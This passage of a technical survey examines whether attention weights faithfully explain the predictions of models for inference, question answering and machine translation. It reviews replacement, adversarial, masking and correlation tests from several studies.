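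Pruthi and colleagues showed people the adversarial heat maps, which none of the three main papers had done. Three graduate students reviewed models' predictions of whether the subject of a short biography was a physician or a surgeon. All the models relied partly on gender and were about 96 per cent accurate. With the original attention weights, the students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions, and they rated the highlighted words 3.00 out of 4 for capturing what drove the model. With weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, they judged that gender had influenced none of the predictions, but they rated the highlighted words 1.00, the lowest possible score. That adversary had usually put all its attention on a single uninformative token.

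Pruthi and colleagues had also trained a model of their own to keep its attention off gender words, with no other constraint on where it attended. It still highlighted words such as "medicine". The students again saw no influence of gender, and this time rated the highlights at 2.67.

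## Do the findings hold for inference and question answering?

Vashishth and colleagues argued that the doubts raised in 2019 apply to models that read a single text. In inference and question answering, where a second text determines what matters in the first, they concluded that attention weights reflect the model's reasoning. Their main evidence is that replacing the weights severely harms a model's performance on these tasks but barely affects a text classifier. The difference is large, but much of it comes from how they built their models. Even if a model cannot work without its attention weights, the weights may still rank the importance of words wrongly.

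### Attention as a gate

The argument starts from the gate, a common component of neural networks. A gate multiplies a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the signal itself, so that some parts pass and others don't. Vashishth and colleagues use the form

$$h(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

where $X$ is the input, $\sigma$ squeezes $g(X)$ into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To turn this into attention over one text, they let $f$ leave the input unchanged, set $g(X) = c^\top \tanh(WX + b)$ and put the softmax in place of $\sigma$. Since $W$, $b$ and $c$ are the same for every text, the score of a position depends only on its own hidden state. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that such weights are gates and "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

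The reduction no longer holds when there is a second text, because the score then also depends on the query. In the passage about Mary and John, the hidden state at "kitchen" should score high for "Where is Mary?" and low for "Where is John?", but a function of the passage alone would give it the same score for both questions.

The algebra is inexact in one respect, because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, so each weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, unlike an ordinary gate. The conclusion is harder to accept than the algebra, because a gate still controls how much of a hidden state reaches the output layer. If the gate at "waste" is open and the others are nearly closed, the prediction comes from the hidden state at "waste". In Wiegreffe and Pinter's guide test, weights from single-text models also helped a simpler network, so they carried real information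 about which words mattered. The gating argument helps explain how the model computes its weights, but it doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

### Replacing the weights

Vashishth and colleagues then measured how much accuracy a model loses without its learned weights. In one condition, they fixed all weights at the same value during training and testing. In another, they trained the model normally and made the weights uniform only for the test. In a third, they shuffled the learned weights at test time. The table shows the results for their basic model, a recurrent encoder with additive attention. MultiNLI is an inference dataset drawn from more varied sources than SNLI, and Yelp is a collection of reviews with ratings.

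| Data | Accuracy with learned weights | Uniform in training and testing | Uniform in testing only | Shuffled in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
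| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |

Training a classifier with uniform attention weights lowers its score by at most one point. The same change lowers a model's score by 41.8 points on SNLI, an inference dataset, and by 30.8 points on CNN and 44 to 48 on bAbI, which test question answering.

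The IMDb model loses 0.8 points when it is trained with uniform weights, and 6.3 when it is trained with learned weights that are then replaced by uniform ones. So the task hardly needs learned attention, but a model trained to use it does depend on it to some extent. The 6.3-point loss is more relevant here because an explanation concerns the trained model. It is still far smaller than the losses on question answering.

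### Is it the task or the design?

On SNLI, the model with uniform weights scored 33.9 per cent. The largest of the three classes makes up about 34 per cent of the test set, so the model did no better than always giving the most common label. Vashishth and colleagues also tried a design in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. This model scored 78.1 per cent with learned weights and 33.9 per cent with uniform weights.

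The formulas explain the coincidence: in both designs, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the hypothesis affects the prediction only by changing the weights. Uniform weights remove that effect, and entailment can't be judged without the hypothesis. The experiment therefore removes one of the two texts as well as the attention. In question answering, a model that can't use the question can still guess among the places or people that the passage mentions, which presumably explains why the scores with uniform weights are still between 44 and 52 per cent on bAbI and about 33 per cent on CNN.

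Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, built a model without this bottleneck. It encodes both texts, computes attention over each separately, and gives the classifier both summary vectors, their difference and their product. On SNLI, this model scored 80.7 per cent with learned attention weights and 80.4 per cent with uniform weights. The corresponding scores were 66.7 and 65.9 per cent on MultiNLI, and 83.0 and 82.9 per cent on pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to recognise paraphrases.

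So inference doesn't need attention any more than sentiment classification does, provided that the second text can reach the classifier another way. Vashishth and colleagues measured a property of models in which attention is the only link between the texts. Whether their result applies to another system depends on how that system connects its two texts. Neely and colleagues did not run the same comparison on question answering, where averaging a long article would probably do more harm than averaging a 14-word premise.

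### What people saw in the heat maps

Vashishth and colleagues also checked heat maps by hand. They drew 100 samples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights from each of IMDb and bAbI, and mixed the two kinds together. Annotators judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction, and agreed closely with one another. The table gives percentages for each combination of relevance judgement and correct or incorrect prediction.

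| Data | Weights | Correct, highlights relevant | Correct, highlights irrelevant | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 91 |
| IMDb | Shuffled | 9.5 | 74.5 | 84 |
| bAbI | Original | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| bAbI | Shuffled | 9.5 | 14.5 | 24 |

With the attention weights shuffled, 84 per cent of predictions on IMDb were still correct, compared with 24 per cent on bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights explain the predictions on bAbI but not on IMDb.

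The annotators, however, judged only relevance, which is a matter of plausibility. They found the original highlights relevant 84 per cent of the time on IMDb and 98.5 per cent on bAbI, so a reader who saw only the heat maps would have trusted both models. The contrast between the tasks comes from the model's accuracy after the attention weights were shuffled, which needed no annotators to measure.

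In 22 per cent of the shuffled bAbI samples, the words with the most weight happened to be relevant, and the model answered 43 per cent of these samples correctly. When the top words were irrelevant, it answered 19 per cent correctly. On IMDb, relevant top words gave no such advantage (79 per cent correct, against 85 per cent with irrelevant ones). These are small samples, but they suggest that accuracy in question answering depends on which words get the most weight, and not only on whether the weights have been shuffled.

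### Why the correlations look worse

Question answering is among the tasks where attention weights correlate least with the two other measures of importance in Jain and Wallace's test. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ for each measure, with IMDb for comparison. The ranges on SNLI cover its three labels.

| Data | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No mixing of words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
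| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |

Inference looks much like classification here. Question answering looks worse, although it is the task on which shuffled weights did the most damage.

The conflict on bAbI may be partly due to differences in the models' accuracy. Jain and Wallace's LSTM correctly answered only 48 per cent of the questions with two supporting sentences and 62 per cent of those with three, while the corresponding models of Vashishth and colleagues correctly answered over 90 per cent. But the studies also conflict on CNN and the easiest bAbI task, where their models had similar accuracy. On CNN, the correlation is 0.20 and shuffling lowers accuracy by 54.8 points.

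Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. Shuffling almost always moves the largest weights, which is enough to destroy an answer that depends on one or two positions, whatever the order of the rest. Kendall's $\tau$ depends mostly on the order of the rest. The passages in the two-sentence bAbI task average 67 tokens, which form 2,211 pairs. If attention and gradients agree perfectly on the top six tokens and order the other 61 at random, the 381 pairs that include a top-six token agree, and the expected $\tau$ is 0.17, the figure Jain and Wallace report. Weak agreement spread over the whole passage, with no agreement at the top, could also produce 0.17, so we can't tell from $\tau$ alone which of these happened.

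Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, avoided some of this noise by using Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves and so gives large weights more influence. For ordinary LSTMs, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.58 on CNN and 0.56 on the easiest bAbI task. These results indicate closer agreement than Kendall's $\tau$ did, but they are still below the 0.80 found on IMDb. On the two-sentence bAbI task the correlation was only 0.16, but that model got 60 per cent of its answers wrong.

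The tests also differ in that a shuffle moves weight among hidden states, while gradients and leave-one-out scores measure the importance of words. Mohankumar and colleagues found that question-answering models tend to attend to the answer word itself. For "Where is Mary?", the weight would be on "kitchen", whose hidden state also contains information from the earlier words "Mary went to the". Deleting "Mary" would remove the link to the question, so leave-one-out would rank "Mary" high even though it receives little attention. The weights could accurately reflect the importance of the hidden states and still mislead someone who reads them as a ranking of words. This fits the last column of the table, where the encoder doesn't mix words and the correlations are much higher. However, those models are much worse at question answering, so word mixing may not be the only reason for the difference.

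The other methods also disagree with one another on paired texts. Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one) and three related methods. In their LSTM, the average $\tau$ across all methods was 0.42 on single texts and 0.23 on pairs. LIME and integrated gradients agreed at 0.65 on IMDb but only at 0.27 on SNLI, where attention agreed with integrated gradients almost as well (0.26). Similarly, Jain and Wallace had noticed that SNLI was the only dataset on which leave-one-out scores did not agree better with gradients than with attention.

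Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation doesn't measure the quality of an explanation. They ask which of two words should rank first if the two together signal a contradiction. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) repeats the objection, arguing that it is hard to demand that attention agree with established methods if those methods don't agree with one another. The objection weakens the negative evidence on question answering but provides no positive evidence.

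### A model can need its weights and still rank words wrongly

Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention doesn't explain a prediction if the model doesn't need it. Vashishth and colleagues come close to asserting the converse, that attention explains the prediction if the model does need it. A small example shows why this doesn't follow. As before, each token contributes its value times its attention weight, and the sum of these contributions determines the probability.

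| Token values | Attention weights | Weighted sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, −2, −2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0, 4, −2, −2 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

With uniform weights, the model is no better than a coin toss, so it depends on its attention weights. Yet a heat map would show the first token as the darkest, even though it contributes nothing. Deleting that token and rescaling the weights raises the probability to 0.98, while deleting the second token instead lowers it to 0.50. The weights carry information because they keep the third and fourth tokens out of the sum, but they rank the first two incorrectly.

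A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the weights as a whole affect the model's predictions. Testing whether high weights mark the important positions requires removing particular positions and comparing the effects.

Vashishth and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's comparison between erasing the top position and erasing a random one. The difference in effect was small for single texts, even when the two attention weights were far apart, but substantial for pairs. Mohankumar and colleagues erased hidden states from highest to lowest attention until the decision changed. In ordinary LSTMs for classification, this often meant erasing a large part of the text. In question answering, the decision changed quickly because the answer words' states were erased first. Paraphrase detection took more erasures, which they attributed to the model having to consider the whole sentence.

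This is the best evidence that attention is more faithful in question answering. It applies to hidden states at the attention layer, and it is stronger for the top of the ranking than for the lower parts.

Masking input words is a stricter test for anyone who wants to highlight words by their attention weights. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, used SNLI, all three bAbI tasks and four classification datasets. They masked the 10% of words that a method ranked highest, retrained the model on the masked texts, ranked the remaining words again, and continued in steps of 10%. If the method is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when random words are masked. Retraining gets the model used to masked text, and ranking again catches redundant words that become important only once others are gone.

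One study compared attention with gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. No method was consistently the best, and how faithful a method was depended on both the model and the task. A good result on one inference dataset therefore doesn't support a general claim about paired texts. Some of these comparisons are also unstable. On the two-sentence bAbI task, the study's LSTM averaged 68 per cent over five training runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 49 to 77.

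*ICE* provides newer evidence on inference from seven language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all far larger than the LSTMs of 2019. The researchers averaged the attention weights across each model's many layers. For each example, they kept the fifth of the tokens with the most attention, deleted the rest, and measured how well the prediction was preserved. They did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, the attended tokens preserved the prediction better than the random sets in 64 to 86 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. All seven models scored higher on e-SNLI than on SST, but three scored well above their e-SNLI results on the longer IMDb reviews.

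The result can depend heavily on the intervention. When the researchers replaced the other tokens with tokens from unrelated examples instead of deleting them, the rate for Llama 3.2 fell from 86 to 43 per cent, which is worse than random, while the rate for Qwen 2.5 stayed at 77 per cent. In separate trials with three differently worded prompts, GPT-2 gave the right label for only 31 to 34 per cent of e-SNLI examples, about chance, yet attention still beat the random sets in 64 to 96 per cent of comparisons. Attention may therefore point to the tokens behind a prediction even when the prediction involved no inference.

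### Do adversaries exist for paired texts?

Using the per-instance adversary, Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output on SNLI, bAbI and CNN, although they allowed a larger change in output for question answering. In one example, the passage is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is "Where is Sandra?". Alternative weights changed the output by only 0.003, but "garden" appears in both sentences, so a model can produce the answer from either one. In their CNN example, the question asks which minister found a camera in a shop, and the article names her in two places. The adversary appears to have moved the attention weight from one mention to the other.

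Such cases explain how an adversarial search can succeed where shuffling nearly always fails, because a random shuffle rarely moves the attention to the second "garden" and the search is designed to find such alternatives. How serious these cases are depends on what the attention is used for. Both mentions of the minister are the correct answer, so the two heat maps for the CNN article hardly contradict each other. But attention on John's sentence would be a bad explanation for an answer about where Sandra is.

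The stricter test, the model-consistent adversary, has been applied much less to these tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the question of when such adversaries exist to later work. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, used the test on seven classification datasets and obtained adversaries with average JSDs from 0.19 on the tweets to 0.66 on AG News. They also tried it on SNLI and bAbI, but it did not produce different attention weights there.

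If this failure reflects a real constraint, it supports treating attention weights as explanations. In the design that Wen and colleagues used, one set of parameters has to adapt the weights to each question or hypothesis across every pair of texts, and there may be few ways to do that well. When only one position holds the answer, a model also can't move much weight off it without changing its prediction.

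But Wen and colleagues describe the attempt in a single sentence, without figures. They don't report which values of $\lambda$ they tried, how often they restarted the training, or how close the adversaries came. The training could have settled on a poor solution, or a different balance between copying predictions and changing weights might have worked. Even for classification, the range of useful $\lambda$ values is narrow, and they used values from 0.0002 to 0.0008.

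The adversary's task may also have been harder than necessary, since it has to reproduce the first model's predictions, including the wrong ones. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that this severely limits the search, because a model that repeats the same mistakes will tend to rely on similar patterns in the data, and so on similar attention. An adversary that only had to be equally accurate would have more freedom. The objection is stronger for question answering, where the models make more mistakes. Wen and colleagues' LSTM correctly answered 74 per cent of the two-sentence bAbI questions and 57 per cent of the three-sentence ones.

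The result may not hold for another model design on the same data. In Neely and colleagues' model, uniform attention weights lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.3 points. An adversary for that model could presumably make the weights nearly uniform with almost no loss of accuracy.

We would learn little from even a successful search about whether the original weights were faithful because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, changing the training objective produces a different model from the one we want to explain. A search can, however, show whether the predictions alone determine the attention. For inference and question answering, a curve of output change against attention change, like those Wiegreffe and Pinter drew for classification, would be far more informative than a report that the method failed. Later work with attention on these tasks has mostly tried to improve the weights instead.

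### How much the attended states reveal about the output

In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues tested whether the hidden states with the most attention carry the most information about the model's output. They measured this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

To estimate it, they grouped the hidden states from all test texts by attention rank, with the highest-weighted state from each text in one group, the second-highest in another, and so on. They sorted the states into 50 to 200 clusters of similar vectors and calculated the mutual information between cluster and output for each group. Then they checked whether groups with higher attention also had higher mutual information, using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that penalises mistakes at the top of the ranking more heavily.

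Wen and colleagues found that the correlation averaged 0.92 across their datasets for an LSTM with additive attention, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention across all the encoders they tried. Correlations were generally lower on inference and question answering than on classification, especially when the encoder didn't combine information across words. They also replaced the softmax with a function that produces less even weights. The correlation rose or stayed the same in 59 of 63 classification settings, but in only 20 of 27 for question answering and 6 of 9 for inference.

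In another experiment, they fixed the attention scores and trained the rest of the network from scratch. The correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, fell by 1.70 on the easiest bAbI task but by only 0.07 on SNLI. So the trained attention layer identifies the informative states on bAbI, but most of the correlation on SNLI remains without it.

A high correlation in this test is only limited evidence that a heat map is right. The method groups states from the whole test set, so it can show that the states with the most weight are informative on average, but not that the shading of any one text is correct. The test also concerns hidden states, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the connection back to the input words. A state may also carry information that the output layer doesn't use.

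Another reason the measure suits inference poorly is that the encoder reads the premise without seeing the hypothesis, so the state at "guitar" carries little information about whether an unknown sentence follows from the premise. A low correlation on SNLI could therefore mean that no premise state carries much information about the label by itself, rather than that attention falls on the wrong states.

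Their adversarial classifiers had attention far from that of the original models, but their correlations were at most 0.09 lower. Wen and colleagues see this as a sign that attention is robust to manipulation. It could equally mean that each network's weights are highest wherever that network has stored the information, as Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with hidden pronouns would lead us to expect. In either case, the measure gives similar scores to two very different heat maps, so a reader can't use it to tell which words mattered.

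### Models built to make attention more faithful

Mohankumar and colleagues have a simpler explanation than gating for why changed weights often leave the output alone. If the hidden states are all nearly the same, any weighted average of them is nearly the same too. They measure this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and their mean $\bar{v}$:

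$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(v_i, \bar{v})$$

A similarity of 1 means that all the states point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs, similarity was between 0.46 and 0.77 for classification, 0.56 for SNLI and between 0.43 and 0.56 for question answering. The somewhat lower values for question answering are consistent with shuffling the attention weights doing more damage there. But the ranges overlap, so similarity between states is unlikely to explain the whole difference between tasks.

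They then trained a "Diversity LSTM" with a penalty on conicity that forces the hidden states apart. The table compares it with an ordinary LSTM and gives Pearson correlations between attention weights and gradients.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, diverse | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 78.2 | 77.0 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora paraphrases | 78.7 | 78.4 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
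| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI, two | 40.1 | 40.2 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| bAbI, three | 47.7 | 50.9 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| CNN | 63.1 | 58.2 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The penalty raised the correlation in paraphrase detection and in every question-answering task, but lowered accuracy on CNN by about five points. On SNLI the correlation fell, and it fell further with integrated gradients, from 0.38 to 0.26. This exception for inference is another reason not to treat all paired texts alike. On the two-sentence bAbI task, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.70 even though the model still answered most questions wrongly.

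Human judges preferred the new model's heat maps in 99.0 per cent of the bAbI samples they compared, 88.4 per cent of the Quora pairs and 62.2 per cent of the SNLI pairs. The new weights are therefore more plausible, at least to the computer science graduates who judged them. On the Quora pairs, the ordinary model put 23 per cent of its attention on punctuation, and the new model put 3.4 per cent there.

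Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, took almost the opposite approach. At each training step, they looked for the small change in attention scores that would most disturb the prediction, and trained the model to give the same prediction despite it. The method doesn't need labels, so they could also train on unlabelled pairs of texts. With the best version, the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients rose from 0.638 to 0.773 on CNN, from 0.741 to 0.808 on SNLI and from 0.517 to 0.647 on MultiNLI. Accuracy also rose, by nearly nine points on CNN, so some of the increase in correlation may come from a better model with more training data.

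Mohankumar and colleagues consider it an improvement when shuffling the attention weights changes the output more, while Kitada and Iyatomi train models so that slight changes to the weights affect the output less. A model could meet both goals, since shuffling changes the weights much more than the perturbations Kitada and Iyatomi trained against. But measuring only how sensitive the output is to the weights doesn't show which kind of sensitivity a faithful explanation requires.

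## Do they hold for translation and other text generation?

A translation model chooses each word of its output from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In the design behind most of this research, an encoder reads the source sentence and a second network, the decoder, writes the translation, with new attention weights over the source at every step:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad h_\alpha^t = \sum_{i} \alpha_{t,i}\, h_i$$

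Here $x$ is the source sentence, $y_t$ is the output word at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the words already written, and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight on source position $i$ at step $t$. Papers usually show the weights for a whole translation as a grid.

A translation model uses the words it has already written as well as the source text. After "ladies and", for example, it hardly needs the German original to write "gentlemen". An explanation of that word should therefore show both how much the source text contributed and which source words mattered. Attention weights over the source text can't directly show that it contributed almost nothing, because they sum to one at every step.

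The large vocabulary also makes it harder for an adversary to find other attention weights that give the same output. Matching probabilities for 50,000 words constrains the weights far more than matching a classifier's few labels, and usually no other weights will reproduce all the probabilities exactly. Other weights may still rank the same word first, which is the looser standard used in the main experiments on translation.

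### How much does translation need attention?

Vashishth and colleagues repeated their replacement test on English–German translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many of the short word sequences in a model's output also occur in a human translation. On Multi30k, a set of image captions, their recurrent model scored 31.3 with learned attention weights. The score fell by 10.4 points when they used uniform weights in both training and testing, and by 29.4 points when they trained the model normally and used uniform weights only in testing. On news commentary, where the model scored 12.6 with learned weights, the same two changes lowered the score by 8.7 and 11.8 points.

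The gating argument doesn't apply here, since each weight depends on the decoder's state as well as the source. These losses are also better evidence than those on SNLI, where uniform weights prevented information in one of the two texts from reaching the classifier. In translation, every source state still reaches the decoder through the average, but the decoder receives the same average at every step and has to keep track of what it has already translated. A model trained with uniform weights kept two-thirds of its score on captions and less than a third on news, perhaps because averaging a longer sentence loses more information.

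Part of the damage at inference comes from accumulated errors, because each wrong word becomes context for the next. To test whether a particular word depends on its attention weights, one has to change the weights at that word's step and hold the other steps fixed.

### Other weights, same word

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, ran that test on an LSTM that translates German into English. For each of about 139,000 output words, they kept the model's preceding words, replaced the attention weights at that step, and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They separated function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words, such as "material". The table gives the percentage of words that stayed the same.

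| Attention weights at the tested step | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the top weight moved | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform | 53 | 11 |
| Top weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of these three | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |
| Only the top position kept | 71 | 83 |

When translating one German sentence, a model wrote "accessible" while attending mostly to "verfügbar", the German equivalent. It still wrote "accessible" when "verfügbar" had no weight and "alle" ("everyone") had the most. Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions.

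For content words, their own figures are more favorable to attention than this conclusion suggests. The model produced the same content word 83 per cent of the time when given only the most heavily weighted hidden state, and a different word 85 per cent of the time without that state. So the most heavily weighted state is usually one that the word depends on, as in question answering.

Function words depend less on where the attention goes. They still need some information from the source, since commas were the only ones the model still produced with all weights at zero. But for about half of them a uniform average of the source was enough, presumably because the preceding words made them predictable. Some content words behaved similarly. The model still produced "course" in 87 per cent of cases and "states" in 73 per cent, probably because they so often follow "of" and "united". How predictable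 a word is from its context may therefore matter more than its grammatical class.

When the attention weights were changed, the model still produced the end-of-sentence marker 94 per cent of the time. Moradi and colleagues think the decoder tracks length in other units, and they warn against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the classification results. Moradi and colleagues tried only three replacements, so a full search would find more alternatives. But their criterion is lenient, because a word can still rank first after its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Uniform weights are also hardly a rival explanation, since they favor no source word.

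No model had computed the replacement weights, and the same was true of Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. But Pruthi and colleagues showed that models can be trained to give little attention to words they rely on, both in classification and in sequence-to-sequence tasks such as translation.

### Training a model to depend on its weights

In a later paper, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned the three replacements into a score. A model's faithfulness is the share of its output words that change under all three, with repeated shuffles. They then trained models to score higher by adding a term to the usual loss:

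$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha')$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the word the model predicted with its original attention weights, and $\alpha'$ is an altered set of those weights. The added term penalizes the model if the word remains probable when the weights change. Training with this loss from the start worked poorly, so they first trained a normal model and then fine-tuned it with this loss.

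| Translation into English from | Content words, before | Content words, after | Function words, before | Function words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 78% | 89% | 33% | 82% |
| German | 76% | 89% | 32% | 86% |

The new loss raised BLEU by 0.7 points for Czech and 0.4 for German compared with ordinary models that were also given extra training. Unlike the new loss, merely concentrating attention on fewer words did not make it more faithful, so a heat map with one very dark word is not necessarily a more faithful one. In the Czech model, a penalty on spread-out weights halved their entropy, a measure of spread, but the faithfulness score stayed at 33 per cent for function words and fell to 73 per cent for content words.

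The faithfulness score measures whether the output depends on the weights, not whether the weights rank individual positions correctly. The large gain on function words is also hard to interpret. If "of" can be predicted from the preceding words, the original model made no error by ignoring the source, and the new training changes the model instead of explaining it.

### Matching words is not explaining them

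Researchers have often read a translation model's attention weights as a word alignment, a list of which source word corresponds to which output word. People can annotate alignments by hand, so agreement with those annotations is a convenient test. Koehn and Knowles warned in 2017 that attention and alignment "may in fact dramatically diverge", as quoted in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) still treats high agreement as a sign that attention is more interpretable.

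Agreement between attention and a word alignment is evidence that attention is a plausible explanation, but not necessarily a faithful one. To choose between "go" and "goes", a model may need the subject as well as the verb, and *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) reports that attention for verbs extends beyond the aligned word. If a model mistranslates a word because it used the wrong part of the source, a faithful explanation has to disagree with the correct alignment.

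Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore tested explanations against the model's behavior. They took the words that a method ranked highest, from both the source and the translation so far, and trained new networks to predict the model's next word from those words alone. They scored each method by the perplexity of the best network, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, so lower is better. For one transformer, the perplexity was 13.8 when attention chose the words, 10.7 when the size of gradients did, and 5.5 when the words were chosen by removing each one and measuring the effect. A gradient method that other researchers had proposed for extracting alignments scored 119.5. The words chosen by attention were thus useful for predicting the model's output, but much less so than those chosen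 by removal.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that attention can align words poorly for a reason that helps explain the model's prediction. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and matched each output word to the source word with the most attention. Even in the best layer, the alignment error rate was 47.7 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for GIZA++, a standard statistical alignment tool. In about 61 per cent of the errors, the output word attended mainly to the source sentence's final punctuation mark or end marker.

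A transformer multiplies each attention weight by a value vector, a transformed version of the hidden state. In all five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, the value vector at one of those two final positions was close to zero, so attention to that position adds almost nothing to the decoder. By attending to it, the model can use less of the source even though the weights must sum to one.

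To check this, they added small amounts of noise to the source words, then separately to the words already written, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. In their example, "gentlemen" depended heavily on the preceding words and had much of its attention on the final tokens. Across the dataset, 49 per cent of prepositions and similar words had more than half their attention on those tokens, compared with 7 per cent of numbers.

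Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention is well suited to interpreting translation models. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the weights, combined with the lengths of the value vectors, help show how much the model draws on the source. An ordinary heat map omits those lengths, so it would make a full stop look like the reason the model produced "gentlemen". The evidence about which source word mattered is weaker. When they ignored the final tokens, the alignment error rate fell only to 39.3 per cent, and a better alignment would not by itself have shown that the weights explain the model's output faithfully.

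### Newer models and longer outputs

Results are similar for speech. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared the decoder's attention with the effects of masking parts of a recording, in speech recognition and speech translation. They estimate that attention captures about half of the input's relevance. When they masked the encoder's hidden states instead, the figure rose to between 52 and 75 per cent at best. The mixing of information within the encoder can therefore explain some, but not all, of the gap between attention and importance.

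Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used eight explanation methods to guide a smaller translation model, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter had used attention to guide a simple classifier. For translation from German, French and Arabic into English, attention was among the three most helpful methods when it came from Marian-MT, a family of models for single language pairs. Attention from the larger multilingual model mBART helped less, and for German it lowered BLEU in three of the four ways they tried to combine it with the smaller model's own attention. Value zeroing, which measures the effect of setting a position's value vector to zero, did best for mBART in every case. The explanations came from models that had already seen the correct translation, so a method could help the smaller model by leaking information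 about the answer, which seriously limits the test as evidence of faithfulness.

Large language models have many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied four such models on translations that depend on earlier sentences, such as choosing the right German pronoun for "it". In EuroLLM 1.7B, they examined two heads that attended strongly to a relevant word, and varied that attention from 1 to 99 per cent. Accuracy did not change significantly, which they suspect is because other heads attend to the same word and compensate. A large weight in one head is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on that head's attention. Forcing certain other heads to attend to relevant words did raise accuracy on a pronoun test,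 by up to 3.6 points from 83.1 per cent.

Combining heads works better. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, a method that learns how much each head's attention weights should count in predicting the effect of removing part of the input. It performs about as well as methods that require far more computation. This is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what a generated text depends on, but extracting that information requires a separate training step based on the effects of removal.

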